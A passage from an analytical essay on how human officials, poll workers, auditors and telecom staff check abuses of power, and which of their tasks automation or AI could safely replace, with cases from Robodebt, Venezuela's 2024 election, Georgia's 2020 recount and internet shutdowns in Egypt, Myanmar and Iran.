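Government software can also be slow to change. Robodebt took 18 months to get from Cabinet approval to its full launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines a later Australian failure. Parliament changed the rules for cancelling benefits, but the responsible department did not update its policies and computer systems and took a long time to notice. Language models will probably shorten such delays, since rewriting an instruction in plain English is easier than rebuilding old code, but testing,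 procurement and lawsuits will still take time.

### The case for a responsive civil service

Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could let new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. This concession is important because people vote for a programme, and if unelected officials can delay it until its sponsors leave office, the vote has decided less than it should. Tony Abbott, whose government introduced Robodebt, said before he took office that he wanted to tell the public service how to carry out his policies instead of relying on it to tell him. There is nothing sinister in that, and Trump's order on policy posts rests on the same principle. It requires officials to carry out the administration's policies faithfully but does not require them to support the president personally or politically.

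Officials can also use their discretion badly. Ten years after the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, only about 1 per cent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children, largely because local officials had delayed and evaded the ruling. When a policy needs many people to carry it out, they can block a just one as effectively as an unjust one. Dismissing a federal employee for poor work can take six months to a year, and an administration that inherits an obstructive office may lose much of its term before it can act.

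Delay hurts ordinary people too. The US Social Security Administration estimated that nearly 30,000 people died in 2023 while waiting for decisions on disability benefits. If software can decide straightforward claims in a day, a rule that keeps clerks in the process as a defence against dictatorship makes sick people wait longer.

These are good reasons not to give every official a veto over policy, but they do not excuse what happened in Australia, where officials failed both the elected government and the public. Cabinet approved a scheme without learning that it relied on averaging or that lawyers doubted its legality. Ministers could have asked Parliament to change the law, and voters could then have judged them on that change.

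Officials can have a right to object to an order without a right to block it. German civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful must tell their superior and, if the superior insists, the next one up. If that person confirms the order, they must normally carry it out, but can ask for the confirmation in writing. They must still refuse to commit an obvious crime or violate human dignity. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission suggested that an independent legal opinion should accompany any budget proposal to Cabinet similar to Robodebt. Either procedure would delay a lawful policy by days or weeks, but would leave a document with a name on it, making it harder to deny responsibility for an unlawful policy later.

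### Which decisions need people

Most civil service work is of little use to someone planning a power grab. A leader gains almost nothing from controlling the arithmetic on millions of ordinary tax returns, but a great deal from deciding whom the state prosecutes. The tasks below are ordered roughly from most to least useful for that purpose.

| Task | How a leader could use it against opponents | What a person should decide | Cost of keeping people |
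|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution and detention | Charge or lock up rivals | Every case | Low |
| Payments | Cut off salaries, grants or pensions | Any refusal to pay money that is due | Low if ordinary payments stay automatic |
| Licences for media and parties | Close a broadcaster or keep a party off the ballot | Every refusal or withdrawal | Very low |
| Audits and inspections | Pick out critics for scrutiny | Changes to how software selects targets | Moderate |
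| Tax and benefit processing | Very little, unless the rules change | Demands for repayment and changes to the rules | High if people check every file |

Prosecution is the clearest case for keeping people. The US Justice Department has roughly 6,000 federal prosecutors in its regional offices. At $200,000 each they cost $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.02 per cent of federal spending, and using humans gives no foreign rival an advantage. But prosecutors' power to resist depends on who can remove them. In September 2025 the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, Erik Siebert, left under pressure from Trump after his office doubted the evidence against New York's attorney general, Letitia James. His successor, Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never prosecuted a case, obtained indictments of James and of the former FBI director James Comey within weeks. That November a judge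 dismissed both because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, and two grand juries later declined to charge James again. Siebert's reluctance only briefly delayed the charges, while the judge and jurors, whom the president could not dismiss, stopped the cases.

Detention needs the same independence, which takes a modest number of staff. If a government detains 1,000 people a day and an official outside the arresting agency spends two hours on each case, 250 officials on duty are enough.

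**Payments** need a different rule, with human approval required only when the government wants to withhold money that the law says it owes. This would be much cheaper than checking every payment. The US Treasury makes more than a billion payments a year, and checking a billion at one minute each would occupy more than 8,000 people full-time. They would soon approve whatever appeared on the screen, because people tend to trust a computer's recommendations. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted a demand from Musk's associates for access to the payment system. The department put him on leave and he retired, and the new Treasury secretary approved the access within days. A single official who can be removed is therefore a weak safeguard, and joint approval of the kind suggested for armed systems would be stronger.

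**Licensing** involves so few decisions that automating it would save almost nothing. Because a small board can make those decisions, a leader can fill it with allies, as Hungary's government did with its media regulator. A right of appeal to an independent court matters more here than the number of officials.

Audits are an intermediate case. Software that picks suspicious tax returns by a fixed rule may be fairer than an inspector with a grudge, so people should control changes to the rule rather than each selection.

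**Benefit processing** is where human checks cost the most and are most likely to be cut to save money. Software can safely approve many claims because a mistaken payment rarely ruins anyone, but recovering money carries more risk. If officers had spent three hours on each of Robodebt's 866,857 planned reviews, the work would have taken 2.6 million hours, or about 1,600 officers for a year. At A$100,000 each, they would have cost about A$160 million, compared with the A$1.1 billion in gross savings that DHS predicted. That forecast was too high, because it counted false debts as savings and earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money really owed.

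Whoever controls the rules can still redirect an automated benefits system, as Schneier and Sanders fear. A government could require several officials to approve any change to those rules and publish it 30 days before it takes effect. Emergency changes could take effect sooner, but the legislature could cancel them. This costs far less than keeping thousands of clerks, and elected leaders could still change the policy openly. If DHS had published its averaging rule a month before the launch, welfare lawyers could have tested it on the case of a student who had worked only half the year before the first 20,000 letters went out.

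## Running elections with many citizens: Venezuela in 2024 and Georgia in 2020

A leader can move or dismiss civil servants, but most of the people who run an election are citizens who work for a day. The United States had about 775,000 poll workers in 2020. They check voters' names, hand out ballots and close the polling place, usually while party witnesses watch. A leader who wants a false result has to win these people over or find a stage of the count that does not need them. Venezuela's government found such a stage in 2024, and President Nicolás Maduro stayed in office even though volunteers proved that he had lost.

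### How volunteers documented Maduro's defeat

Maduro's main opponent in the election of 28 July 2024 was Edmundo González, a retired diplomat who stood because the authorities had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado. Venezuelans vote on about 30,000 touchscreen machines. The machine prints a slip showing the voter's choice, and the voter checks it and drops it in a box. When the polls close, the machine prints a tally sheet with each candidate's total before sending the result to the National Electoral Council in Caracas.

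According to the Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), the tally sheet carries the signatures of poll workers and party witnesses, a digital signature, a QR code containing the results, and a number computed from the machine's vote record that would change if anyone altered the record. Each party's witness has a right to a copy. Poll workers then open about half the ballot boxes and count the slips by hand in public.

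Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez, introduced this system in 2004, when he was popular and wanted to rebut false accusations of fraud. At first the council chose 1 per cent of the boxes for hand counting, and critics suspected it had rigged the other 99 per cent. According to *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition* (Kronick, 2024), that controversy led the council to raise the share to about half and to let poll workers draw the boxes by lot on the spot.

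The opposition expected the council to hide or falsify the result. It trained 90,000 party representatives and told them not to leave without their copy of the tally sheet, according to ABC News' *Venezuela's opposition secured over 80% of crucial vote tally sheets*. They scanned the sheets' QR codes with a custom-made app, and other volunteers took the paper to scanning sites by motorcycle, car, bicycle and boat. Soldiers and officials stopped some machines from printing sheets or took the sheets away by force, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Actas* (2024).

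Shortly after midnight the council declared that Maduro had won by 51.2 per cent to 44.2. The law required it to publish results by polling station, but it gave none and blamed a cyberattack. By 1 August the opposition had posted tally sheets from 24,532 of 30,026 polling stations, or 81.7 per cent. These showed González with 67.1 per cent and Maduro with 30.4. The missing stations had about 3.6 million registered voters, fewer than González's lead of 3.9 million, so González would have won even if all of them had voted for Maduro.

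### Whether the sheets were genuine

Independent analysts checked different parts of this evidence. In *Vote tallies provided by Venezuela opposition casts doubt on official election results*, Garcia Cano, Goodman and Kastanis (2024) decoded the QR codes for the Associated Press and confirmed a large González lead, but could not verify that the sheets were authentic. The UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) found every security feature on a small sample of sheets but did not check the vote totals. The Carter Center examined original sheets and found no discrepancies between 100 random scans and the published figures. It called the government's claim of mass forgery implausible.

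Kronick's argument holds even for readers who distrust the opposition. Maduro's party also had witnesses who were entitled to the same tally sheets, and the council held the hand-count forms. If the opposition's published figures were false, thousands of Maduro's own supporters would have had proof, yet none produced any. A journalist told Kronick that poll workers probably opened closer to 30 per cent of the boxes than the required half, which is still about 9,000 boxes.

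### Why he stayed

The opposition's proof came too late to stop the announcement that Maduro had won. The working paper *Information Asymmetries and Outside Options on Election Day* (Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles, 2026) compares when each machine printed its sheet with when the opposition scanned it. It estimates that the government could tell before 7 p.m. that Maduro had lost, and that by 8 p.m. too few votes remained for him to catch up. The opposition had only about a quarter of the sheets by midnight.

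In between, the flow of results to Caracas slowed or stopped for about two hours, officials kept opposition witnesses out of the tallying room, and government figures began hinting at victory. The QR app may have given the campaign results sooner than the scan times suggest, but the campaign's spokesman said around midnight that it had only about 30 per cent of them.

The Carter Center reports that only three council officials could see the results that night. Tens of thousands of people guarded the count at the polling stations, but producing the national total required only those three. The lowest-count rule predicts this weakness. The witnesses could show that the total was false, but the procedure gave them no way to block it.

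Corrales and Kronick (2025), in *How Maduro Stole Venezuela's Vote*, explain that Maduro had kept such a transparent system because it would make a victory convincing, and a loyal army would keep him in power if he lost. The Supreme Court endorsed the result in August without publishing its method. By mid-August the authorities had detained at least 2,000 people, and in September González fled to Spain.

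Maduro lost power only when American forces captured him in January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reported on 3 December that nobody had set a date for a new vote.

Proof of fraud has sometimes been the deciding factor in a ruler's fall. In the Philippines in 1986, about 30 computer workers walked out of the official count because the published totals did not match their data, while a citizens' group produced a rival tally. Two weeks later part of the army mutinied, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled. Witnesses can give soldiers a reason to desert and a sign that others may do so, but they can't force them to, and in Venezuela the army stayed loyal to the government.

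### Georgia's three counts

Georgia's officials could enforce the result they counted. After the November 2020 presidential election, the machine count put Joe Biden narrowly ahead of Donald Trump. State law required an audit of one race, and the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a Republican who supported Trump, chose the presidential race. Because the margin was so small, he had every ballot counted by hand.

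Over about six days, workers in all 159 of Georgia's counties counted about five million ballots by hand. Working in pairs, they read each ballot, sorted the ballots into piles by candidate and counted the piles while party monitors watched. They found Biden ahead by 12,284 votes, 386 fewer than his lead of 12,670 in the certified machine count. Trump then asked for a second machine count, which put Biden ahead by 11,779.

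The exercise also showed that several counties had missed more than 5,000 votes, about 2,600 of them in Floyd County, where staff had not scanned some ballots. Most of the missing votes were for Trump, so adding them reduced Biden's lead. The scanners had accurately counted the ballots they were given.

Georgia's two Republican senators had already called on Raffensperger to resign. In December Trump asked the governor, Brian Kemp, to summon the legislature to overturn the result, and Kemp refused. On 2 January 2021 Trump called Raffensperger and said "I just want to find 11,780 votes", one more than Biden's lead. He also suggested that Raffensperger was running a legal risk. Raffensperger replied that Trump's data were wrong. A grand jury in Atlanta indicted Trump in 2023 over his efforts to change the result, but a new prosecutor dropped the case in November 2025.

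Raffensperger could refuse partly because Georgia's voters had elected him and the president could not dismiss him. He could also point to three counts. To give way, he would have had to either get counties to change their figures or announce a total that anyone could disprove by adding up the county results.

Ordinary election workers had less protection. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani falsely accused two of them, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, of adding fraudulent ballots in Atlanta. Threats drove Freeman from her home, and in 2023 a jury awarded them $148 million. Georgia's legislature also weakened Raffensperger's position in 2021 by removing him as chair of the State Election Board and letting the board suspend the officials who run county elections.

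### Fights over old ballots

The dispute over the 2020 election resumed after Trump returned to office. On 28 January 2026 the FBI took more than 600 boxes of ballots and records from Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Judge rules Justice Department can keep seized Fulton County ballots* (2026) traces the investigation to a referral from a presidential appointee. Yoon had sent soldiers to South Korea's election commission over a similar claim of fraud. In Fulton County, by contrast, the FBI had a warrant and the county could challenge the seizure in court.

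The challenge failed in May. Judge J.P. Boulee called parts of the FBI's affidavit "troubling" but ruled that the county had not shown a callous disregard for its rights. He noted that this seizure had not interfered with certifying an election (Sneed, 2026, *Judge won't order DOJ to return seized 2020 ballots to Fulton County*), which suggests that he might treat a seizure during a count differently.

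In April the Justice Department had also obtained a subpoena for the names and contact details of the county's thousands of 2020 election staff and volunteers. AP's *Justice Department can keep 2020 election ballots seized from Georgia’s Fulton County* (2026) reports that the county called the subpoena harassment, while the administration said it was examining past problems to protect future elections. Officials also obtained records from Maricopa County in Arizona, demanded the 2024 ballots of Wayne County in Michigan, and sued states for voter data. Whatever investigators find, prospective volunteers now know that federal agents may ask for their names more than five years after an election.

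In November a state judge ordered Fulton County to give the State Election Board unredacted copies of the same records. The county appealed, arguing that handing them over would threaten ballot secrecy (Groves, 2026, *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board*). A judge then halted the handover hours before it was due (Raw Story, 2026, *Last-minute twist yanks FBI-seized ballots from Trump allies' grasp*).

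### Where AI could replace people or help with fraud

Many American states compare the signature on a postal ballot with one on file. In 2020 Clark County, Nevada, let a machine approve about 30 per cent of signatures and had staff examine the rest. If software handled a million ballots and wrongly rejected 2 per cent, to use invented numbers, it would cancel 20,000 votes, more than Biden's lead in Georgia. Someone who controlled the software's settings could also make it stricter only where the other side is strong. A sensible rule would let software accept a signature but never reject one. If it accepted 90 per cent of the million, staff would need about 3,300 hours to check the other 100,000 at two minutes each.

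Voter challenges are even easier to abuse. Georgia's 2021 law lets a voter challenge an unlimited number of other people's registrations. ProPublica found in 2023 that six people had filed about 89,000 of roughly 100,000 challenges. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 100,000 challenges would take 25,000 hours, or about 160 officials working full-time for a month. AI could write a million challenges, each with a plausible explanation, and county officials would still have to read them. Limiting how many challenges each person may file would stop this and cost less than hiring reviewers. Letting software do the reviewing would give whoever controls it power over the voter list.

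AI can also produce convincing pictures of tally sheets. *Falsifying Vote Tallies is Very Hard* (Caracas Chronicles, 2024) points out that a forger in Venezuela would have needed to match the codes and tens of thousands of witnesses' signatures. Image generators make the signatures easier to imitate. A digital signature is much harder to fake, but a government that controls the signing keys could sign false sheets itself. Kronick warned that the council could invent machine-by-machine results that no statistical test would expose, and suggested checking them against the pen-signed hand-count forms. Copies that witnesses publish on election night are another defence, because sheets forged later would have to contradict them. In Venezuela, Maduro's government never published a rival set of tally sheets.

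Adding up the results is the easiest stage to automate, because software has done most of the work for decades and few people are left to replace compared with other stages. In Manila in 1986, the workers who walked out were operating the computers. If the system had needed no operators, nobody at the official count would have seen that the announced totals didn't match the computer totals. Publishing every polling station's result protects this stage better than adding staff, because any party can then check the sum.

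### What the people cost

Paying 775,000 poll workers an assumed $200 each would cost $155 million per national election. Recruiting them is harder, and about half of American election authorities reported difficulty doing so in 2020. Shortages can also make the staff more partisan. In Venezuela, Carter Center observers saw polling stations open late because poll workers had not shown up, and party agents took over their jobs.

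A full hand count costs far more with long American ballots. In 2023, Mohave County, Arizona, tested one on 850 ballots with 36 contests each. The staff took three days and made 46 errors in 30,600 contests. Officials estimated that counting 105,000 ballots would take at least 245 people almost three weeks and cost more than $1.1 million, and the county's supervisors rejected the plan. Political scientists who studied Wisconsin's 2011 statewide recount found that places that first counted by hand had made larger errors on average than places that used scanners.

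Short ballots make hand counting much more practical. Taiwan's poll workers held up and read out some 14 million presidential votes in 2024 and finished the same evening. But people who want to disrupt an election can exploit a demand for hand counting. In September 2024 Georgia's State Election Board ordered poll workers at every polling place to count the number of ballots by hand. Local officials warned of delays and errors, and the courts struck the rule down.

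### Checking a sample

In a risk-limiting audit, people can check the machine count without recounting every ballot. Auditors draw paper ballots at random and read them until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won, or until they have counted all the ballots by hand. The risk limit, α, is the highest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner.

In the simplest version, for two candidates, auditors start with a score of 1. If the reported margin is m, they multiply the score by 1 + m for each ballot for the announced winner and by 1 − m for each ballot for the loser. They stop when the score reaches 1/α. If the race was really tied, the score stays at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the reported margin is right, the logarithm of the score grows by about m²/2 per ballot, so the audit needs roughly

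2 ln(1/α) / m²

ballots. At α = 5 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 3. A 10-point margin then needs about 600 ballots and a 2-point margin about 15,000, whether the electorate is one million or one hundred million.

Some scanners record how they read each ballot, so auditors can compare those records with the paper ballots. If the reported winner leads by a fraction m of the ballots but actually lost, at least a fraction m/2 of the records must be wrong. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots include none of these errors is then about e^(−nm/2), so auditors need to check about 2 ln(1/α)/m ballots to reduce that chance to α. Colorado has audited this way since 2017.

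| Reported margin | Ballots to read without scanner records | Ballots to compare with scanner records, if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 60 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 600 |
| 0.25 points | 960,000 | 2,400 |

The margin in the last row is close to Georgia's in 2020. Georgia's risk limit was 10 per cent, which lowers the sample from 960,000 ballots to about 740,000. If finding each ballot takes five minutes, the sample requires more than 60,000 hours of work. Sorting all five million ballots at 20 seconds of labour each takes about 28,000 hours, so a full hand count was the sensible choice.

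### How much protection an audit keeps

Counting paper ballots by machine and then auditing them keeps most of the protection with a small part of the labor. In a race with a 2-point margin, auditing 15,000 ballots at five minutes each takes 1,250 hours, spread across a state. One person who altered the scanners' software might change the result if there were no audit, but with an audit a plotter has to change the paper too. Reversing a 2-point result among five million ballots means switching more than 50,000 of them. If nobody could switch more than 100 at one polling place without someone noticing, the plotter would need accomplices at more than 500 places.

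Audits work only if the paper ballots record what voters chose. When researchers at the University of Michigan changed one vote on every printed ballot in a mock election, only about 7 per cent of voters reported the error to a poll worker. Most Georgians vote on machines that print their ballots, and an audit of a misprinted ballot would confirm the misprint. Ballots that voters mark by hand avoid this problem. Auditors also need an unbroken record of who held the boxes and a full list of the ballots, which Floyd County did not have in 2020. An audit cannot help a voter whom officials wrongly removed from the register.

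Audits save the labour of counting, but they still need party witnesses and local officials whom the national government cannot dismiss. Venezuela had paper slips, a well-designed system and three more audits scheduled after the vote, one of which would have compared a random sample of machines with the slips and the central totals. The electoral council cancelled all three without giving a reason. In Georgia, a plotter would have had to stop 159 counties from checking their ballots in front of both parties.

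## Internet shutdowns: telecom and platform staff in Egypt, Myanmar and Iran

Venezuelans could prove that Maduro had lost because volunteers scanned the tally sheets and posted them online. A government can prevent this by switching off the network, though Yoon did not do so in South Korea. Before Uganda's presidential election of 15 January 2026, the communications regulator told mobile operators to switch theirs off, according to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites.

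If carrying out an internet shutdown order takes hundreds of engineers at dozens of companies, some of them may stall or refuse. The shutdowns in Egypt, Myanmar and Iran took very few people.

### How a country goes offline

The internet consists of networks that pass traffic to one another. Each network holds blocks of addresses, called prefixes, and its routers announce to neighbouring networks which prefixes they can reach. These announcements spread around the world through the Border Gateway Protocol. If a provider's engineers withdraw them, routers abroad no longer have a path to its customers, even though the cables still work.

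Engineers can also leave the announcements in place and set the routers to discard the traffic, a method called null routing. The addresses still appear to exist from abroad, but nobody can reach them. Staff at a mobile network's operations centre can turn off data for everyone, or disable only the cells (the areas that each mast serves) around a protest.

Each method takes a few engineers a few minutes, so the number of companies that have to agree matters far more than the number of people they employ.

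### Egypt, January 2011

Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013) reconstructed Egypt's shutdown from routing records in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. It began at 00:12 Cairo time on 28 January 2011, three days into the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Within about 20 minutes, roughly 2,500 of the country's 2,928 visible IP address prefixes had disappeared. By 01:30 only 176 remained. Glanz and Markoff (2011) reported in *Egypt Leaders Found ‘Off’ Switch for Internet* that Egypt had more than 20 million people online.

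NForce's *Egypt leaves the internet (and returns)* (2011) lists Egypt's four big internet providers as Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. Vodafone and Etisalat also ran mobile networks, as did a fifth company, Mobinil, so the government needed about five large firms to comply. The monitoring firm Renesys saw the providers disappear one after another, a few minutes apart, and thought it looked as if each had received a phone call.

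The five providers were not fully independent of one another. The state controlled Telecom Egypt, which owned almost all the country's fibre, leased it to the others, and held about 45 per cent of Vodafone Egypt. The international links ran through one building in Cairo, the Ramses Exchange. Glanz and Markoff report that engineers disagreed about whether someone there had changed the routers' settings or cut the power. Dainotti and colleagues concluded that the shutdown depended on the small number of state-controlled parties involved and required no new technology.

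Vodafone said that Egyptian law entitled the authorities to order a suspension and that it was obliged to comply. It added that it had employees to protect, and that the authorities could have closed its network themselves, which would have delayed its restoration. The government also used emergency powers to make the mobile operators send out government text messages. Vodafone called this unacceptable, but only after the messages had gone out.

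There is no public record of any company refusing. One provider, Noor, stayed online for three more days, but its customers included the stock exchange and banks, so it was more likely exempt than defiant. When Noor also went offline on 31 January, its support staff blamed "technical problems" (O'Brien, 2011, *Connectivity status for Egypt*).

The shutdown lasted more than five days and did not keep Mubarak in power. He resigned on 11 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown spread the protests, because people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see what was happening. But the organisers had already planned mass marches for Friday 28 January, so it is hard to separate the effect of the shutdown from the effect of the marches.

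### Myanmar, 2021–2022

Telenor, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, came closer to resisting than any operator in Egypt. It had run a mobile network in Myanmar since 2014 and employed 747 people there, according to NDTV. When the army seized power on 1 February 2021, soldiers went to the operators before dawn with rifles and wire cutters. The New York Times reported that they ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and cut some wires without knowing what they were.

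Telenor published the orders it received in *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022*, which has twelve entries for the first two weeks. The army had it block Facebook on 4 February and Twitter and Instagram a day later. On 6 February the army ordered all operators to shut down mobile data nationwide, though phone calls and text messages still worked. According to Telenor's *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021), the order relied on the telecommunications law and cited fake news and the stability of the nation as reasons. Telenor complied, saying that its local company was bound by local law. The data network came back on 7 February.

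On 14 February, Telenor stopped publishing the orders it received, because the authorities had made it clear that further disclosure could have serious consequences for its staff. It kept assessing each order for legality and proportionality, but outsiders could not see the results. When mobile data was cut again in mid-March, Telenor protested to the regulator, but this had no effect. That summer, Reuters reported that the army had told senior telecom executives not to leave the country without permission and had pressed operators to finish installing equipment for intercepting calls and messages.

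In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group of Lebanon, later explaining that it would not activate the interception equipment. A legal memo by Gerry (2022) examined how the network would then pass to a Burmese company, Shwe Byain Phyu. The sale went through in March 2022. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) addresses a complaint from 474 civil society groups that Telenor had left without proper due diligence, consultation or disclosure.

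A more compliant supplier took over, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In Myanmar, the new supplier also got the records of millions of customers. Telenor's employees could not protect those customers, because the army could threaten any employee individually.

### Iran, 2019–2026

Iran's government has spent years reducing the number of parties whose cooperation it needs to shut down the internet. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company runs the country's main international gateway, and domestic operators depend on it for their links abroad. Iran has also built the National Information Network, a domestic internet that can keep government services working when the country is cut off from the global internet, which makes shutdowns less disruptive for the state.

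In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran's method still resembled Egypt's. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iran's allocated prefixes visible worldwide fell from about 85 per cent before the shutdown to 55 per cent at its lowest point. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, reports that providers went offline at very different times. IODA saw a subtler approach in 2022, when the government cut mobile networks each night for about two weeks but left fixed lines running to limit the damage.

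On 8 January 2026, during protests over living costs, Iran's government cut nearly all communications. It could block international traffic at the gateway, but Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports that it needed Irancell, which has about 70 million active SIM cards, to switch off its own domestic network. Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls, though a cybersecurity expert quoted by L'Orient Today puts the delay at an hour or an hour and a half. Irancell's majority shareholders, who have ties to the security forces, replaced him with a military veteran.

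Rafiei has given no public explanation, so it is unclear whether he was resisting or just slow. Irancell's customers could phone one another for up to two hours longer while the authorities were moving against the protests. This is the clearest example in the three countries of one person delaying a shutdown. The government dismissed him for it within weeks, and the blackout continued. One UN expert estimated that government forces had killed at least 5,000 civilians.

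Iran's latest national shutdown began at the end of February, when the United States and Israel attacked the country, and ended on 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it from 1 March and count 86 days, while Cloudflare counts 88. Internet scans soon detected only about 1 per cent of the usual number of devices in Iran, although most Iranian address prefixes remained in global routing tables.

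To see how the government was doing this, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent repeated connection requests from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York to one address in each announced prefix. About 97 per cent went unanswered for weeks. Many of those addresses would not have answered anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Iran was offline. The timing is better evidence. On 26 May, about 430 prefixes changed state for all five cities within about 18 hours. This points to one central decision, because hundreds of separately run networks would have been unlikely to come back together by chance.

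A few Iranian services remained reachable from abroad throughout the shutdown because their traffic did not pass through the gateway. The cloud company ArvanCloud received about 98 per cent of its connections through foreign sites. The owner of two popular video services had 5 of its 15 IP prefixes on a British content network, and those kept working while the others depended on the gateway. The government did not control these outside routes, but they did not let ordinary Iranians reach the outside world.

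During this shutdown the government also began selling exemptions. From 14 April it offered "Internet Pro", unfiltered access for officials and approved businesses. Giving access to the people whose complaints would matter most makes the next shutdown easier to sustain. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate that the blackout cost Iran's economy about $40 million a day, or about $3.4 billion over 86 days. According to IT Brief UK, traffic rose to as much as 90 per cent of its earlier level after the blackout ended, then settled at about 59 per cent.

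### Fewer hands each time

In 2011 Mubarak's government needed about five companies to cooperate in shutting down Egypt's internet. In 2026 Iran's government could cut the country off from the world through one state gateway, and it needed the mobile operators only to stop Iranians calling one another. The need for cooperation was therefore already a small check on shutdowns before anyone thought of replacing network engineers with AI, and AI played no part in making it smaller. An AI system that manages routers could replace the last few engineers, but that would give someone plotting a power grab little advantage.

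In India, by contrast, local authorities order the cuts from operators, and almost all of them are regional. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had at least 95 of them, according to CADE's *Global internet shutdowns reach record high in 2025, report finds*. These totals are a poor measure of severity, since a few hours offline during school exams, which Sudan and Iraq both ordered in 2026, count as much as Iran's 86 days. Deliberate cuts are also becoming harder to tell from accidents, according to Internet Society (2026).

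### Censors

Deciding what millions of people may post has taken far more labour than shutting down the internet. In 2013 a Chinese state newspaper reported that about two million people monitored online opinion for the government and companies. A former employee of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, told the news site Protocol in 2021 that the company had about 20,000 content moderators.

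Most of them had little chance to exercise judgment. In 2013, Reuters described Sina Weibo's censorship office in Tianjin, where about 150 young graduates worked 12-hour shifts. Software flagged suspicious posts, and each censor had to review at least 3,000 an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. One former censor said that new colleagues were often torn about the work but later went numb.

The best evidence of foot-dragging concerns the company rather than its staff. The political scientist Blake Miller analysed leaked internal documents from Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, and found that it disobeyed 16 per cent of the government's censorship directives, mainly because it feared losing users if it censored more strictly than its rival Tencent. It also had room to choose because it received orders from different government bodies. The documents date from the early 2010s, before President Xi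 Jinping tightened control of the internet, so the share is probably lower now.

Protocol's source described a similar case at ByteDance, where moderation offices had asked for an algorithm to detect Uyghur speech on Douyin livestreams so that they could cut the streams off. The team decided not to build it, partly because it didn't have enough data in the language. Technical limits can give staff a polite way to refuse, but only until the technology improves.

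Automated censorship has since improved. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that flags politically sensitive content. One example used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which readers could take as a remark about the regime. Keyword lists miss such allusions, which is partly why censorship used to need people who understood them.

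Outside China, platforms have been cutting moderators openly. In 2025 TikTok put hundreds of British trust and safety jobs at risk and planned to replace a Berlin team of about 150. It said automated systems already removed more than 85 per cent of the content that broke its rules. A contractor in Barcelona cut about 2,000 moderators' jobs that year after losing its work for Meta, though Meta said it was moving the work elsewhere. There is little public evidence on how many censors Chinese platforms have replaced.

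Requiring platforms to employ many human censors would be a mistake, for the same reason as requiring more informers. Moderators also spend their days looking at violence and abuse, and software can spare them much of it. But people should decide how to respond when a government demands that something be removed. If a platform receives 10,000 such demands a year and a lawyer spends two hours on each, 12 or 13 lawyers can handle them all.

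### Owners and headcount

The Weibo findings and the shutdowns both suggest that, in communications, having many owners who don't answer to the ruler protects more than having many employees. Weibo's 150 censors worked through the material they were given, but the company held back on censorship because it had a competitor.

In 2012, Renesys applied this idea to shutdowns by counting the companies in each country that had their own connections abroad. It judged 61 countries to be at severe risk of disconnection because they had only one or two such companies, and 32 to be resistant because they had more than 40.

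Suppose, with invented numbers, that each such provider has an independent 10 per cent chance of ignoring an illegal shutdown order. The chance that anybody stays online is 10 per cent with one provider, 34 per cent with four and 96 per cent with 30. If the providers are all the same size, the expected share of people who stay connected is 10 per cent in each case, but with 30 providers it is very likely that some pictures get out. Soldiers sent to cut the connections by force would also have to go to 30 companies.

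Having 30 providers makes a shutdown harder only if they are independent in practice. If all of them lease fibre from one state company, a shutdown needs only that company's cooperation. Having many providers also helps less when every chief executive receives the same threat at once.

Having many operators costs little, since competing networks often make internet access cheaper, though building extra links abroad costs money in a small or poor country. The bigger problem is that a government can weaken this safeguard while leaving the operators in place. Russia has far more providers than Egypt or Iran, but a 2019 law makes them install filtering equipment that the regulator controls remotely. In 2021 the regulator used it to slow down Twitter across the country, and the providers, though still under the same owners, could no longer refuse. In China, a state-backed fund instead took 1 per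 cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board in 2021. A law that favours many operators therefore also has to forbid remote switches that bypass them.

### Approvals, publication and protection for staff

Requiring several bodies to approve a shutdown adds almost no burden, because most governments should rarely order one. How well the requirement restrains a government depends on who those bodies are. India requires a senior official's order and a review within days, but the reviewers are also officials, and India has still been among the countries with the most shutdowns for years. In January 2020 its Supreme Court ruled that the government must publish the orders and cannot suspend the internet indefinitely. Many state governments have since failed to publish theirs.

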